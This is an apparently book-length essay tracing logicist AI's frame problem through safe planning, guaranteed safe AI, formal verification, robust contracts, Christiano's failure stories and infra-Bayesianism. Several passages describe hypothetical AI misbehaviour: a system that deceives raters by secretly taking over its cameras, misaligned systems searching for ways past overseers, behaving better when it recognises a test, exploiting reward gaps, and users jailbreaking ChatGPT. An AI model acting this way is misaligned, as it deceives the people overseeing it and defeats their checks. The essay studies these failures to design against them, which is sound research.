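Logicists ran into trouble with very small examples. Suppose a robot has a description of a room in which block A is on block B and block C is on the table. It also has a rule that if it moves a block to the table, the block is then on the table. The robot moves A to the table. It can deduce that A is on the table, but it cannot deduce where C is, because the rules do not exclude the possibility that C moved too. This is the frame problem, which McCarthy and Hayes encountered in their telephone example. A programmer can add rules that moving one block does not change the positions of the others, the blocks' colors or the lights. With 50 actions and 200 properties, there are 10,000 action-property pairs, and most need such a rule.

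The qualification problem is the difficulty of listing every condition an action needs in order to work. In McCarthy's example, a person with a rowboat can cross a river unless the oars are missing or broken, or don't fit the rowlocks. A programmer can write these exceptions into the rule, but someone will always think of another, such as a leak. A robot that had to prove that no exception applied would therefore never start crossing.

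People assume that the boat works until they have a reason to doubt it. Ordinary deduction does not allow this, because a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when another is added. In the late 1970s logicists began to develop non-monotonic logics, in which new information can cancel an earlier conclusion. One approach was to have the program assume that as little as possible changes.

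In 1986 Steve Hanks and McDermott published an example on which this approach fails. Someone loads a gun, waits, and fires it at Fred. In the expected story, the gun stays loaded during the wait and Fred dies. In another, the gun somehow becomes unloaded during the wait and Fred survives. Fred's death and the unloading of the gun are both changes, so a program that only minimizes changes cannot choose between the two stories.

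### McDermott's critique and the replies

McDermott's *A Critique of Pure Reason* appeared in 1987 with responses from other researchers. It carried extra weight because McDermott had been a logicist, as Reichgelt (1987) noted in a review. Logicists hoped to write down what people know before deciding how programs would use it. McDermott thought this could work only if much of the reasoning was deductive. What follows deductively from a set of sentences does not depend on which program draws the conclusion. With other kinds of reasoning, researchers cannot tell what a list of facts can be used for until they have written the program that uses it.

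McDermott thought that most reasoning is not deductive. Someone who finds an empty soda cup may conclude that somebody drank the soda, although it could have spilled. An unsigned note in McCarthy's files, *Difficulties with logic approach to AI* (1986), quotes McDermott's claim that "very few interesting inferences are deductions" and replies that it misses the point, because what matters is which inferences a machine could usefully carry out as deductions. A person who has never studied geometry may see from a picture that a triangle with equal sides has equal angles, but mathematicians can also deduce it, and machines need the deductive version. Finding such deductive versions had always taken many years of slow work, and the note gives no reason to expect faster progress with common sense.

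McCarthy conceded more in his *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (1986). He agreed that inferring the cause of the empty cup takes more than deduction, though he thought deduction was essential to it. He also agreed that nobody had yet written down what people know separately from how they use it, and that even toy worlds still posed serious problems. But his group had already found two ways of getting Fred's death right, and he expected researchers to keep solving such puzzles. He thought an adequate formalism for everyday physics as a whole would take years and probably "a touch of genius".

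Doyle (1987), in *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology*, largely sided with McDermott but wanted to keep the practice of specifying a system before programming it. Doyle mainly argued that reasoning is something an agent does. Two agents with the same beliefs may reason quite differently, because what is worth working out depends on what each wants. A specification therefore has to cover an agent's preferences and plans as well as its beliefs, and Doyle thought most of the formal concepts then available were inadequate for this. Alignment theorists have since taken on much the same task.

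Others were harsher. Bobrow and Stefik (1987), in *Searching Beyond Reason*, thought McDermott had not gone far enough. Birnbaum (1991), in *Rigor mortis*, credited logicists with drawing attention to what a machine knows rather than how it computes, but pointed out how badly logic copes with mistakes. Anything that learns from experience will end up with some conflicting beliefs. In standard logic every sentence follows from a contradiction, so a single error can make a whole store of knowledge useless.

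### Visible and hidden failure

A capability programme is easier to test than a safety programme because success is much more likely if the theory is right than if it is wrong. Suppose a robot built on a sound theory of common sense would complete 90% of its errands, and one built on an unsound theory would complete 20%. If the robot completes three errands in a row, someone who initially gave the theory even odds of being sound should now be about 99% confident in it.

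Suppose a machine built on a sound theory of safety would never cause serious harm, while one built on an unsound theory would cause serious harm in 1 of every 10,000 dangerous situations. After 1,000 tests without harm, the same person should be only 52% confident that the theory is sound, because an unsafe machine would pass all of them 90% of the time. Reaching 99% confidence would take about 46,000 tests without harm. Even that assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the machine does not behave better when it recognizes a test.

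Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver having to step in. They infer that the car probably fails less than once in a million miles. The inference is rather weak, since a car that failed once per million miles on average would still have a 37% chance of covering that distance without a failure. They also note that the inference could stop holding if other drivers got used to such cars and started driving more aggressively around them.

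The history of logicist AI does not quite fit the contrast. In 1986, after 27 years without a general commonsense reasoner, McCarthy could still say that the work needed more time. He also said that the logicists would be defeated if someone found another method that was much better and was not "just logic in disguise". Machine learning eventually met that condition, as language models answer everyday questions about boats and cups without hand-written axioms. The lack of a working machine made people doubt the logicist programme, but a working rival did more to end it. A bad theory of safety could last longer, because people would also struggle to show that a rival theory was better.

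Some safety failures come to light quickly. Dalrymple and colleagues recall that ChatGPT went through months of detailed evaluation, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. This happens when many people look for failures and lose little by finding them. Failures stay hidden when they are rare, when nobody is looking, or when the system itself conceals them. The lack of an outside check is therefore the one possible cause of the earlier programmes' failure that aiming for safety can make worse.

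### Proving one property of someone else's system

The aim of safety also has an advantage, because a safety theorist can check one property and leave the rest to other people, whereas a logicist had to supply everything that makes a machine intelligent. For example, an engineer can show that a calculator program never sends data over the internet by showing that no instruction in it can reach the network, without understanding how the program does arithmetic. Similarly, someone who knows the rules of chess can check that every move a program makes is legal without being able to play well.

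This works when the property concerns only what the program does, or when somebody has already written the rules. But many properties people care about concern effects in the world. Suppose a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Telling someone to take an aspirin may be helpful or dangerous, depending on their allergies and what other medicines they take. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a robust definition of harmful advice would need a very detailed model of the world. They consider instead forbidding the chatbot to give advice it believes to be harmful, but that requires a reliable way to find out what it believes.

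A theorist who wants to prove that a machine does no harm may need much of the common-sense knowledge that the logicists failed to write down. The amount of work depends on the property to be proved, and it can be large even for a safety property.

### Weld and Etzioni's planner

Researchers in the logicist tradition had already tried to make machines safe. *The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) takes its title from Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. Weld and Etzioni imagined a robot that fills a pothole as instructed but leaves a steamroller and an oil slick on a busy highway, and a software agent that frees up disk space by deleting irreplaceable files. They warned that society would reject autonomous agents unless someone found a credible way to make them safe.

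Their planner was a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from the present state of the world to a goal. They added two kinds of constraint. If a user declares dont-disturb(C), whatever satisfies condition C at the start must still satisfy it after every step of the plan. If the user declares restore(C), it only has to satisfy C again at the end. Under restore(C), for instance, an agent that has to search compressed files may uncompress them if it compresses them again afterwards.

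A dont-disturb constraint overrides the user's orders, so the agent refuses an order that it can carry out only by breaking the constraint. An order overrides a restore constraint, so the agent leaves a file uncompressed if it can't carry out the order otherwise. Neither kind of constraint requires the agent to repair problems that existed before it started. An agent can therefore always satisfy any set of dont-disturb constraints by doing nothing, whereas two ordinary rules may contradict each other.

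Here is a small example based on theirs. A disk is 91% full, and the user wants it below 90%. Deleting the file paper.tex would bring it down to 89%. The user has declared that every file must be either on the disk or on a backup tape:

dont-disturb(on-disk(f) ∨ on-tape(f))

The symbol ∨ means "or". Before adding an action to its plan, the planner compares each of the action's listed effects with each constraint. Deleting paper.tex makes on-disk(paper.tex) false. Since on-tape(paper.tex) is also false at the start, deleting the file then would break the constraint. The planner can either reject the action and look for another, or make on-tape(paper.tex) true first by copying the file to the tape. The resulting plan is to copy the file and then delete it. After each step, paper.tex is on the disk, the tape or both, so the plan provably satisfies the constraint.

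This check takes little computation, since the time per new action grows only with the number of effects multiplied by the length of the constraint. Weld and Etzioni compared their method with having an agent prove in a general logic of time that an action was harmless, an approach they considered elegant but intractable.

### An effect missing from the model

Suppose the tape is full, and copying a file to a full tape overwrites the oldest file on it. The oldest file is thesis.tex, which the user has already removed from the disk. The planner's description of copying lists only one effect, that the copied file is now on the tape.

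| | paper.tex on disk | paper.tex on tape | thesis.tex on tape, in the model | thesis.tex on tape, in reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | yes | no | yes | yes |
| After copying | yes | yes | yes | no |
| After deleting | no | yes | yes | no |

The agent destroyed the only copy of the thesis in the step it added for safety. The failure lies entirely in the description of the action, which leaves out an effect, and the reasoning contains no mistake. The planner can prevent effects that occur only under certain conditions by making sure the condition is false. If a programmer had listed the missing effect, the planner could have prevented it by using a tape with room on it.

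Weld and Etzioni stated the assumptions that make such failures possible. They assumed that the agent has complete and correct information about the initial state, that nothing else changes the world, and that every action has predictable effects. They also required each action's description to list every property that the action changes, which they called unpalatable but standard. This keeps the frame problem out of the planner by requiring the people who write the descriptions to think of every change. If a colleague erased the tape between the two steps, this would break the assumption that nothing else changes the world, and the result would be just as bad.

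The user may not discover the loss until they need the thesis, perhaps months later. Until then, the agent appears to have followed its orders and respected the constraint. Safety work in the logicist tradition therefore faced the old problem of describing the world completely, and its failures were easier to miss than a robot's failure to find its way to the airport.

Weld and Etzioni did not claim to have found the right approach, and described their paper as a call to arms. They also considered the second half of Asimov's law, under which an agent must step in when people are about to harm themselves. They expected users to find such an agent extremely annoying, and thought it might neglect useful work and spend all its time looking for dangers. They ended with open questions, the most important being how to drop the assumptions of a static world and complete information.

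### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues take up that question for modern AI. The group includes Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Stuart Russell, who helped develop assistance games. Their approach, called guaranteed safe AI, has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. Assuming the world model is right, a verifier then proves that the system meets the specification, or at least bounds the probability that it doesn't. In the tape example, the world model is the list of actions and their effects, the specification is the dont-disturb constraint, and the verifier is the check that the planner runs before it adds an action.

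They trace the separation into three parts to the General Problem Solver, a program that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon described in 1961, and they count classical planners among the systems that produce plans with a guarantee. Unlike those planners, their proposal allows for uncertainty and does not depend on how the AI system was built. Developers could leave a neural network as it is and block any output that the verifier does not approve.

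The obvious objection is that the first two parts revive the logicists' difficulty. The definition of guaranteed safe AI requires the world model to cover all the future effects that matter to the specification, and the file-copying agent failed because its model left some of these effects out. McCarthy noticed the same limit in 1986. He wrote that reasoning within a model is very like proving that a plan will work, but that deciding whether the model fits the world also takes other kinds of reasoning. Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to a version of this objection, that the world may be too complex to model accurately enough.

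A world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a plan of n steps that is safe in the model will be safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.1%, this lower bound is about 90% over 100 steps and 37% over 1,000. To be 99% sure over 1,000 steps, developers would need an ε of about 1 in 100,000. They would also have to know ε, and a modeler who has never thought of a tape overwriting old files will have left that risk out of both the model and the estimate of ε.

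A modeler can be cautious without assigning probabilities by listing several possible outcomes and requiring safety in all of them. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest this for human behavior because they doubt that anyone could build a model of people that is both accurate and easy to understand. In the tape example, the modeler could assume that copying to a full tape might erase any file on it, so the planner would use another tape and the thesis would survive. But if the modeler assumed that any tape might lose any file at any time, the agent could never delete anything, which would rule out useful deletions along with harmful ones.

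Their next reply is that an AI system could threaten humanity only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, which would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. This is a good answer to the claim that the world is unpredictable in principle, but it does not show that people could build such a model or interpret one that a machine had learned. The verifier's model also has to be right in advance about every route to serious harm, whereas a dangerous system needs only one plan that works and can correct its mistakes along the way.

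Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Regulators and the public could then examine and dispute them, as they do with the safety assessments of nuclear plants. This is a real benefit, but the argument omits an advantage of testing. Explicit assumptions are easy to criticize once someone thinks of the right criticism, whereas a test can reveal a problem that nobody had in mind. A trial run with a full tape, for example, would have destroyed an old file whether or not anyone had thought of that effect. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend using both a world model and testing, and monitoring the system for signs that the model is wrong so that a backup can take over in time.

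Logicists such as McCarthy and Hayes expected people to write the axioms. Dalrymple and colleagues do remove that burden, by suggesting that AI systems could write world models as programs for experts to audit, or learn them from data. Language models have shown that machines can learn a great deal of common sense from data. But the resulting description of the world would still have to be checked, and it would be too large for people to have written by hand.

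The proposal looks strongest for problems that don't require common sense. McCarthy called exact physics an island in the sea of commonsense reasoning. People can calculate the height of a building from the time a dropped object takes to fall, but they need common sense to choose the formula and read the watch. Dalrymple and colleagues list some promising cases, including computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, AI chips that work only in certain places, and DNA synthesizers that cannot make certain pathogens. Even the synthesizer problem gets harder as the specification broadens. A machine can compare an order with a list of known sequences, but rejecting every sequence that could help someone make a pathogen requires a model of how molecules cause disease.

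### Proofs for 123 software libraries

By late 2026, the clearest progress was in verification, mainly of ordinary software. In 2024 Dalrymple and colleagues wrote that proving even simple properties of programs took a lot of highly specialized work, and they hoped that AI could do most of it. AI has since done so on a large scale. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), written with its partner Theorem, describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

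The proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where a test program feeds data into a library. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that for any input under 64 megabytes, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers write into their code). This holds within a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. The proofs run to about 180 million lines, according to *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), from the Russian technology site OpenNET. While working on them, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that earlier testing had missed.

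Birnbaum cited arguments that proving programs correct was unlikely to be possible or useful in software engineering. The bugs alone show this was too pessimistic. The proofs also cover every input up to the size limit, while testing can only sample them.

But the researchers did not have to work out what to prove, because they automatically converted test programs that people had already written into specifications. The libraries and their tests came from a Google project that tests software with huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. Everyone agrees that a library should not crash, and a crash is an event inside the computer, so the specification needs no account of the outside world. However, a decompression library that returned an empty file for every input would never crash, but it would be useless. To rule that out, someone has to state what the right output is. Claude did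 prove that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression method, follows its published standard, but engineers had agreed on that standard long before.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that a team of AI agents completed a machine-checked proof of the theorem in just under two weeks. A separate program confirmed that the statement they proved matched the one in the standard library of Lean, their proof checker. Mathematicians had agreed on that statement for centuries, but nobody has a comparable statement of what it means for an AI system to do no harm.

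When AI writes the specification as well as the proof, it can prove the wrong thing. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes an example from a study by Cornish and colleagues. If 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 9 × 5 = 45. The researchers gave an AI system the false claim that 3ˣ⁺² = 51 and asked it to translate the claim into Lean. The system added the condition that x is a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so anything follows from the premise, and the false claim becomes provable. Birnbaum had objected that a contradiction would make a machine's beliefs worthless. In this example, a contradiction makes the proof worthless, but the proof checker still accepts it.

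Tolmach and Klaus also cite an AI agent that wrote formal versions of graduate-level mathematical statements. Lean accepted 89.5% of them as well formed, but only 60.5% had the intended meaning. In another test, researchers asked Claude for a model of Etcd, a widely used database. Its model passed every check, but it was essentially copied from the appendix of a paper about the general method and had little to do with Etcd's actual code. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells formal verification, so they have an interest in the view that specifications need experts, but the studies they cite do support it.

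Some of these mistakes are easy to detect automatically. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) separates three questions about AI-written proofs: whether the proof checker accepts the proof, whether the theorem refers to the specification, and whether the specification captures what the user wanted. A simple program can answer the first two. The third needs someone who knows the requirement, because a condition that is true of every number would pass both checks and guarantee nothing.

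A requirement is easiest to state when it concerns the system's own states. Wayne (2026), in *What TLA+ can and can't check*, gives the example of a rule that at most one of a set of traffic lights is ever green. This can be written in one line of TLA+, a language for describing how systems change over time. Wayne welcomes the new enthusiasm for verification but rejects the idea that it will solve the problems of AI-written software, partly because "to verify a property, we need to have a property to verify". The traffic-light rule does not ensure that nobody gets hurt at the junction, since that also depends on whether drivers stop at a red light.

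A wrong specification is also a hidden failure, because the machine can check every step of the proof without detecting the error. To catch some errors in the model of a program, Tolmach and Klaus recommend running the model and the program on the same inputs and comparing the results. Engineers can make millions of these comparisons with little effort. To compare a world model with the world in the same way, they would have to let an AI system act and observe what happens, which is safe for copying spare files but not for the actions whose consequences they most need to predict.

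## Worst-case guarantees without a distribution of agents

Claude's proofs about software libraries cover every input up to a size limit, so nobody had to estimate which inputs users would send. Some alignment theorists want similar proofs that a design works for every agent in some class, without having to know which of those agents people will build.

Let U(m, a) be the value of the outcome when designers use design m and the agent turns out to be a. One way to score the design is to average over agents:

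average score of m = Σ P(a) × U(m, a)

P(a) is the probability of agent a, and the sum runs over all possible agents. The other way is to take the lowest value in a class A:

worst-case score of m = the minimum of U(m, a) over all a in A

The second formula contains no probabilities, but calculating it requires deciding which agents belong to A. With three possible agents, the earlier safeguard leads to outcomes worth 10, 10 and 2, while a second safeguard leads to 6, 6 and 5. If the agents' probabilities are 45%, 45% and 10%, the averages are 9.2 and 5.9, so the first safeguard looks better. The worst-case scores are 2 and 5, which favor the second. Someone who uses averages would choose the second safeguard only if the third agent's probability were above 57%.

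The class could also include a fourth agent that defeats both safeguards, so that the outcome is worth 0. If its probability is 1%, both averages fall by 1%, and the first safeguard still looks better. But both worst-case scores fall to 0, so they no longer give any reason to choose between the safeguards. A designer who uses averages can allow for a strange agent by giving it a small probability, but one who uses the minimum has to include it fully or leave it out. If the class is wide enough, theorists can sometimes prove that no design does well against every agent in it.

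### When to assume the worst

In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, Shlegeris (2021) listed several reasons to plan for the worst agent even when most agents are less dangerous, and argued that researchers often confuse these reasons.

One reason to want worst-case guarantees is that an opponent may be searching for flaws. Suppose an AI system can propose a million different plans, and its human reviewers would wrongly approve ten harmful ones. If the system picked a plan at random, a harmful one would get through with probability 1 in 100,000. If it wanted to cause harm and could find the ten plans, it would propose one of them. Fixing nine of the ten flaws cuts the risk from random choice by 90%, but it does not stop an opponent that can find the last one. Even a far-fetched plan matters, because the opponent is looking for any harmful plan that the reviewers would approve.

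A different reason is that a process may draw from a set of mostly bad outcomes. Developers train neural networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's parameters to improve its score. Some researchers think that most of the networks it could produce would be misaligned. But gradient descent does not select networks for being misaligned. Shlegeris points out that if half of the networks it might find were aligned, developers would have a 50% chance of getting an aligned one. In this case, it matters how common misaligned networks are, not just whether any exist.

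Both reasons can apply to the same AI system. A misaligned system may search for ways past its overseers, so a theorist can consider the worst thing it could do and ignore probabilities. But whether training will produce such a system is a question about a distribution, and the theorist still needs to learn about that distribution.

Shlegeris models another use of worst cases on the eavesdropper in cryptography. Cryptographers assume that someone reads every message, although they know this is usually false. A method that works under this assumption also works in every easier situation. If they cannot find such a method, they learn that people have to keep eavesdroppers out in some other way.

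For example, suppose Alice wants to send Bob a yes or a no, and they have privately flipped a coin beforehand. If it landed heads, Alice sends her real answer, and if it landed tails, she sends the opposite. Anyone who intercepts a "yes" learns nothing about her real answer, because Alice had a 50% chance of sending "yes" whichever answer was true. This holds for every eavesdropper who sees only the message, however clever, and Alice does not need to know how common eavesdroppers are or what they want. The guarantee does not cover someone who also saw the coin, or attackers who read secrets from a processor's power consumption.

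Some of Shlegeris's other reasons concern where to spend effort. They justify working on a bad case but are not evidence that it will happen. If a project can fail in 100 independent ways, each with a probability of 1%, the chance of at least one failure is 63%, so it may be worth preventing them all even though each is unlikely. A researcher who thinks a catastrophe is improbable may also study unusually bad scenarios because extra work would make the most difference there.

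### Carroll's contract

Economists have proved a guarantee that covers agents whose abilities are largely unknown. An employer, called the principal, hires an agent and sees the agent's output but not how the agent produced it. The principal knows of one action that yields output worth 100 on average and costs the agent 25 in effort. The agent may have other options, but the principal does not know what they are or how likely they are. In *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, Carroll (2015) asked which contract gives the principal the best result in the worst case. In the model, neither output nor the cost of effort can be negative, the principal cannot make the agent pay anything, and both sides care only about their average gain.

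Suppose the principal pays the agent a share s of output. The known action then earns the agent 100s on average, or 100s − 25 after the cost of effort. An agent that does the best it can for itself will end up with at least this much, whatever other options it has. Since effort never costs less than zero, the agent's pay must also be at least 100s − 25. For every dollar the agent receives, the principal keeps (1 − s)/s dollars. If s is at least 0.25, the principal can therefore count on an average of at least

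(1 − s)/s × (100s − 25) = (1 − s)(100 − 25/s)

Multiplying this out gives 125 − 100s − 25/s, which equals 25 − (10√s − 5/√s)². The squared term is never negative, and it is zero when 10√s = 5/√s, which means s = 0.5. The best share is therefore one half, which guarantees the principal 25.

| Agent's share | Principal's payoff if the agent has only the known action | Principal's guaranteed payoff |
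|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 75 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 60 | 22.5 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 25 |
| 0.75 | 25 | 16.7 |

With a share of 0.25, the agent gains nothing from the known action once effort is subtracted. Carroll assumes that an agent who is indifferent between actions picks the one the principal likes best, so the principal gets 75 if there are no other options. But if the agent can also produce output worth 1 without effort, it will do that and collect 0.25, leaving the principal with 0.75. An effortless option with even lower output could bring the principal's payoff arbitrarily close to 0.

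With a share of 0.5, the known action leaves the agent with 25, so the agent ignores the lazy option. The worst case for the principal is now an action that takes no effort and yields slightly more than 50, which the agent would choose, leaving the principal with slightly more than 25. A principal willing to use probabilities might still choose the lower share. If the only possible unknown action is the lazy one that yields 1, a share of 0.25 gives the principal more on average as long as the probability that the agent has that action is below about a third.

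Carroll proved that no fixed contract guarantees the principal more than the best share does. Suppose the known action always yields 100, and the principal offers a bonus of 50 for any output of at least 80. The bonus pays the agent as much for the known action as a half share would. But the agent may also have an effortless gamble that yields 80 slightly more than half the time and 0 otherwise. The agent would take the gamble, leaving the principal with about 15 on average. Under a half share, the gamble would pay the agent only about 20 on average, so the agent would choose the known action.

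The theorem applies only when the principal does not choose the contract at random. *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem* (Kambhampati, 2022) showed that a principal can improve the guarantee by randomizing over shares. Randomizing can help because the option that is worst for the principal under one share need not be the worst under another.

The guarantee also depends on the agent choosing well for itself. *Contract Design Under Approximate Best Responses* (2025) considers agents that may choose an action slightly worse for themselves than their best option, and evaluates a contract by whichever of these choices is worst for the principal. With the half share, an agent that may fall short of its best result by up to 5 still receives at least 20, so the principal also gets at least 20. The guarantee shrinks in proportion to the agent's mistakes, but it disappears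 if pay has little influence on the agent's behavior.

### When the agent can inflate its output

The principal in this example pays for output that both sides can see. Suppose instead that the principal sees only the agent's report, which the agent can inflate at no cost. With a half share, an agent that does nothing and reports 100 receives 50, compared with 25, net of effort, for taking the known action and reporting honestly. The principal pays 50 and gets nothing. If the agent can report 1,000, the principal loses 500, and the loss is unbounded if the agent can report any number.

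The first part of the proof still works, since the agent does at least as well as it would with the known action. The next step fails because the principal no longer keeps (1 − s)/s dollars for every dollar the agent receives. That relation held only because the agent was paid for real output. Carroll similarly warns that the model is unsuitable when an agent might be able to steal all the output.

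An inspector could restore part of the guarantee. If inspections ensure that a report exceeds real output by at most 10, the agent's pay of at least 25 implies a report of at least 50 on average. Real output is then at least 40 when pay is 25, and the principal is sure of 15. This guarantee requires the principal to know the most that agents can overstate their output, but not how often they lie.

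Developers face the same problem when they reward an AI system for answers that raters approve of. According to *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield treated such a reward in 2019 as an incomplete contract, one that leaves out some of what the principal cares about.

*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) notes that, on this view, an AI system that earns a high reward without doing what people wanted is exploiting a gap in its contract.

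### Christiano's failure stories

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, uses worst cases to reject flawed training methods before anyone builds them. In *My research methodology* (2021) he calls an AI system egregiously misaligned if it strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. He wants a training method with no plausible story of how it would produce such a system. The method also has to be competitive, since developers might not use one that makes their systems much less capable.

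Christiano alternates between proposing a method and looking for a story in which it fails. For example, developers might train an AI system to predict what its cameras will show after each possible plan, have people rate the predicted videos, and have the system carry out the plans whose videos people would rate highest. In the failure story, the system has a better model of the world than the raters do. It finds a plan that undetectably takes control of the cameras and makes them show a good outcome that isn't real. This is a version of the inflated report, since the raters see excellent output while the real outcome may be terrible.

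The system's model of the world may contain the fact that someone has tampered with the cameras. Christiano and colleagues called the problem of getting such facts out of a model "eliciting latent knowledge". Developers could train the system to answer questions such as "is the camera working?", but they can check its answers only where people know the truth. A system that reports what its world model contains and a system that reports what a person watching the video would believe would both get every checkable answer right. Their answers would differ only when the video misleads people, which is when the answer matters most.

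Christiano does not need to know how often training produces the second kind of system. He rejects a method if he can think of one plausible story in which it fails, which is often easier than predicting how real networks will behave. He also checks whether the stories are possible. In one, a system predicts events by simulating the whole world atom by atom. He noticed that no computer could run such a detailed simulation of a world that includes the computer itself, so he replaced this story with one in which the system uses a simpler model that people still find alien.

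Christiano's method is less precise than Carroll's, because "every plausible story" is not a mathematically defined class. He acknowledges this and compares his work with the early days of modern cryptography, when researchers told stories about how someone might learn a secret and only gradually turned them into definitions. At best, he thought, researchers would have convincing arguments and years of failed attempts to find a flaw, followed by a great deal of practical work. He did not expect a proof of safety.

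In 2021 Christiano gave a 25–50% chance of finding a strategy that looked sound by this standard. One commenter objected to his calling egregious misalignment a strange kind of failure, since nobody could yet write down a method that avoided it. Christiano compared it to a program that opens a compressed file and ends up sending the user's keystrokes to a stranger. Careless programming may often allow this, but he thinks a programmer should be able to rule it out without knowing which files people will open.

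By 2025, the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded, had not published a general solution to eliciting latent knowledge. Some of its later work is instead on estimating how likely a network is to produce a rare and harmful output. Those estimates require a distribution of inputs, so part of the programme depends on probabilities again.

### Infra-Bayesianism

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on alignment, applies worst-case reasoning to the environment an agent faces. A standard Bayesian agent assigns a probability to each of its hypotheses about the environment and updates these probabilities as it learns. The usual guarantees for such agents assume that one of the hypotheses is true. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (Gelb, 2025) explains that this assumption can fail when the agent is part of its own environment or shares it with other agents.

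*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with a game. Alice and Bob each assume that the other's strategy belongs to some set H. But a strategy that learns to do well against everything in H may itself be outside H, and if Bob uses one that is, Alice's assumption about him is false.

Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy and a collaborator introduced in 2020, lets a hypothesis leave some things open. Instead of one probability distribution over what might happen, the agent can use a set of distributions, C. It then chooses the policy π with the highest value of

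the minimum of E_P[U(π)] over all P in C

where E_P is the average under distribution P. Probabilities remain inside each member of C, but the agent assigns none to the members themselves.

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues built the first working learning agent of this kind in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026). In one test, the agent chooses between two levers. The first pays out with a probability between 30% and 70%, and the second with a probability between 40% and 80%. The probabilities may change every round, and an adversary may be choosing them. The agent always pulls the second lever, because its worst case is 40% and the first lever's is 30%. It does not switch even if the first lever keeps paying more, since an adversary could be using those payouts to lure it into switching.

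Another test shows how this caution can help and hurt. One lever pays out 70% of the time and the other 30%, and the agent has to learn which is which. In risky worlds, the better-paying lever also has a small chance of causing a loss of 1,000. The standard agent starts with a probability that it is in a risky world, while the infra-Bayesian agent doesn't assign one. The test compares the agents by regret, which is how much less an agent could expect to earn than someone who knew the true world.

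| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Standard, expecting 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Standard, expecting 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Standard, expecting 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent does far better than a standard agent with badly wrong probabilities, but no better than one with the right probabilities. In mostly safe worlds its median regret is about a hundred times as high, because it avoids the better lever even though that lever is usually harmless. People who know roughly how dangerous the world is would often choose the standard agent. The infra-Bayesian agent's good results also depend on the researchers having included the trap among its hypotheses.

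These experiments have only a few possible outcomes and no sequences of connected decisions. Larger problems raise the question of how much computation such an agent needs. In Kosoy and Pathak's version, each arm x, like each lever above, comes with a set of distributions h(x) over what may happen when the learner pulls it. The learner doesn't know h. In every round it picks an arm, and an adversary picks any distribution that h allows for that arm. The value of an arm is its average reward under the worst allowed distribution:

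v(x) = the minimum of E_P[r(x, y)] over all P in h(x)

Here y is the outcome and r is the reward. If V is the value of the best arm, the learner's regret after T rounds is T × V minus its expected total reward. Regret therefore compares the learner with an agent that knows h but cannot predict the adversary's choices.

Kosoy and Pathak found a method for a special case in which rewards and constraints are linear. It runs in polynomial time, which makes it practical, and its regret grows roughly as the square root of the number of rounds, T. Going from 100 rounds to 10,000 multiplies total regret by about ten, so the average shortfall per round falls to about a tenth. No method can do much better. They also proved that several small generalizations of the problem are NP-hard, so no practical method can solve them in general unless P = NP, which is widely believed to be false. Kosoy and Pathak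 call the result a small step toward the efficient learning methods that alignment may require.

The year before, *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) had taken a general theory of how quickly agents can learn and extended it to this worst-case setting. The paper's funders included the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency.

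A good learner can still pursue a bad goal, so none of these results yet guarantees safety. Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) proposes Physicalist Superimitation as a further step, a procedure meant to make an AI system reliably learn its user's values and act on them. Kosoy's funding request, *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, describes the aim as proving that such procedures work under clear assumptions.

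### What principal–agent models can say about AI risk

Carroll's contract belongs to a large economic literature on principals and agents, which some people have used to judge how dangerous AI might be. A central idea is the agency rent, the amount an agent gains beyond the least it would accept for the work. In the half-share example, an agent that takes the known action receives 50 for effort that costs it 25, so its rent is 25.

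The economist Robin Hanson used this idea to criticize a scenario of Christiano's in which AI systems gradually gain influence at people's expense. Hanson thought the scenario required enormous agency rents and that the economic literature gave strong reasons to doubt them. Carlier and Davidson examined the argument in 2020 and asked Christiano about it, and he replied that ordinary rents would be enough because AI systems could accumulate them and later use them to compete or fight with people. A model of a principal hiring an agent does not cover what the agent does with its earnings.

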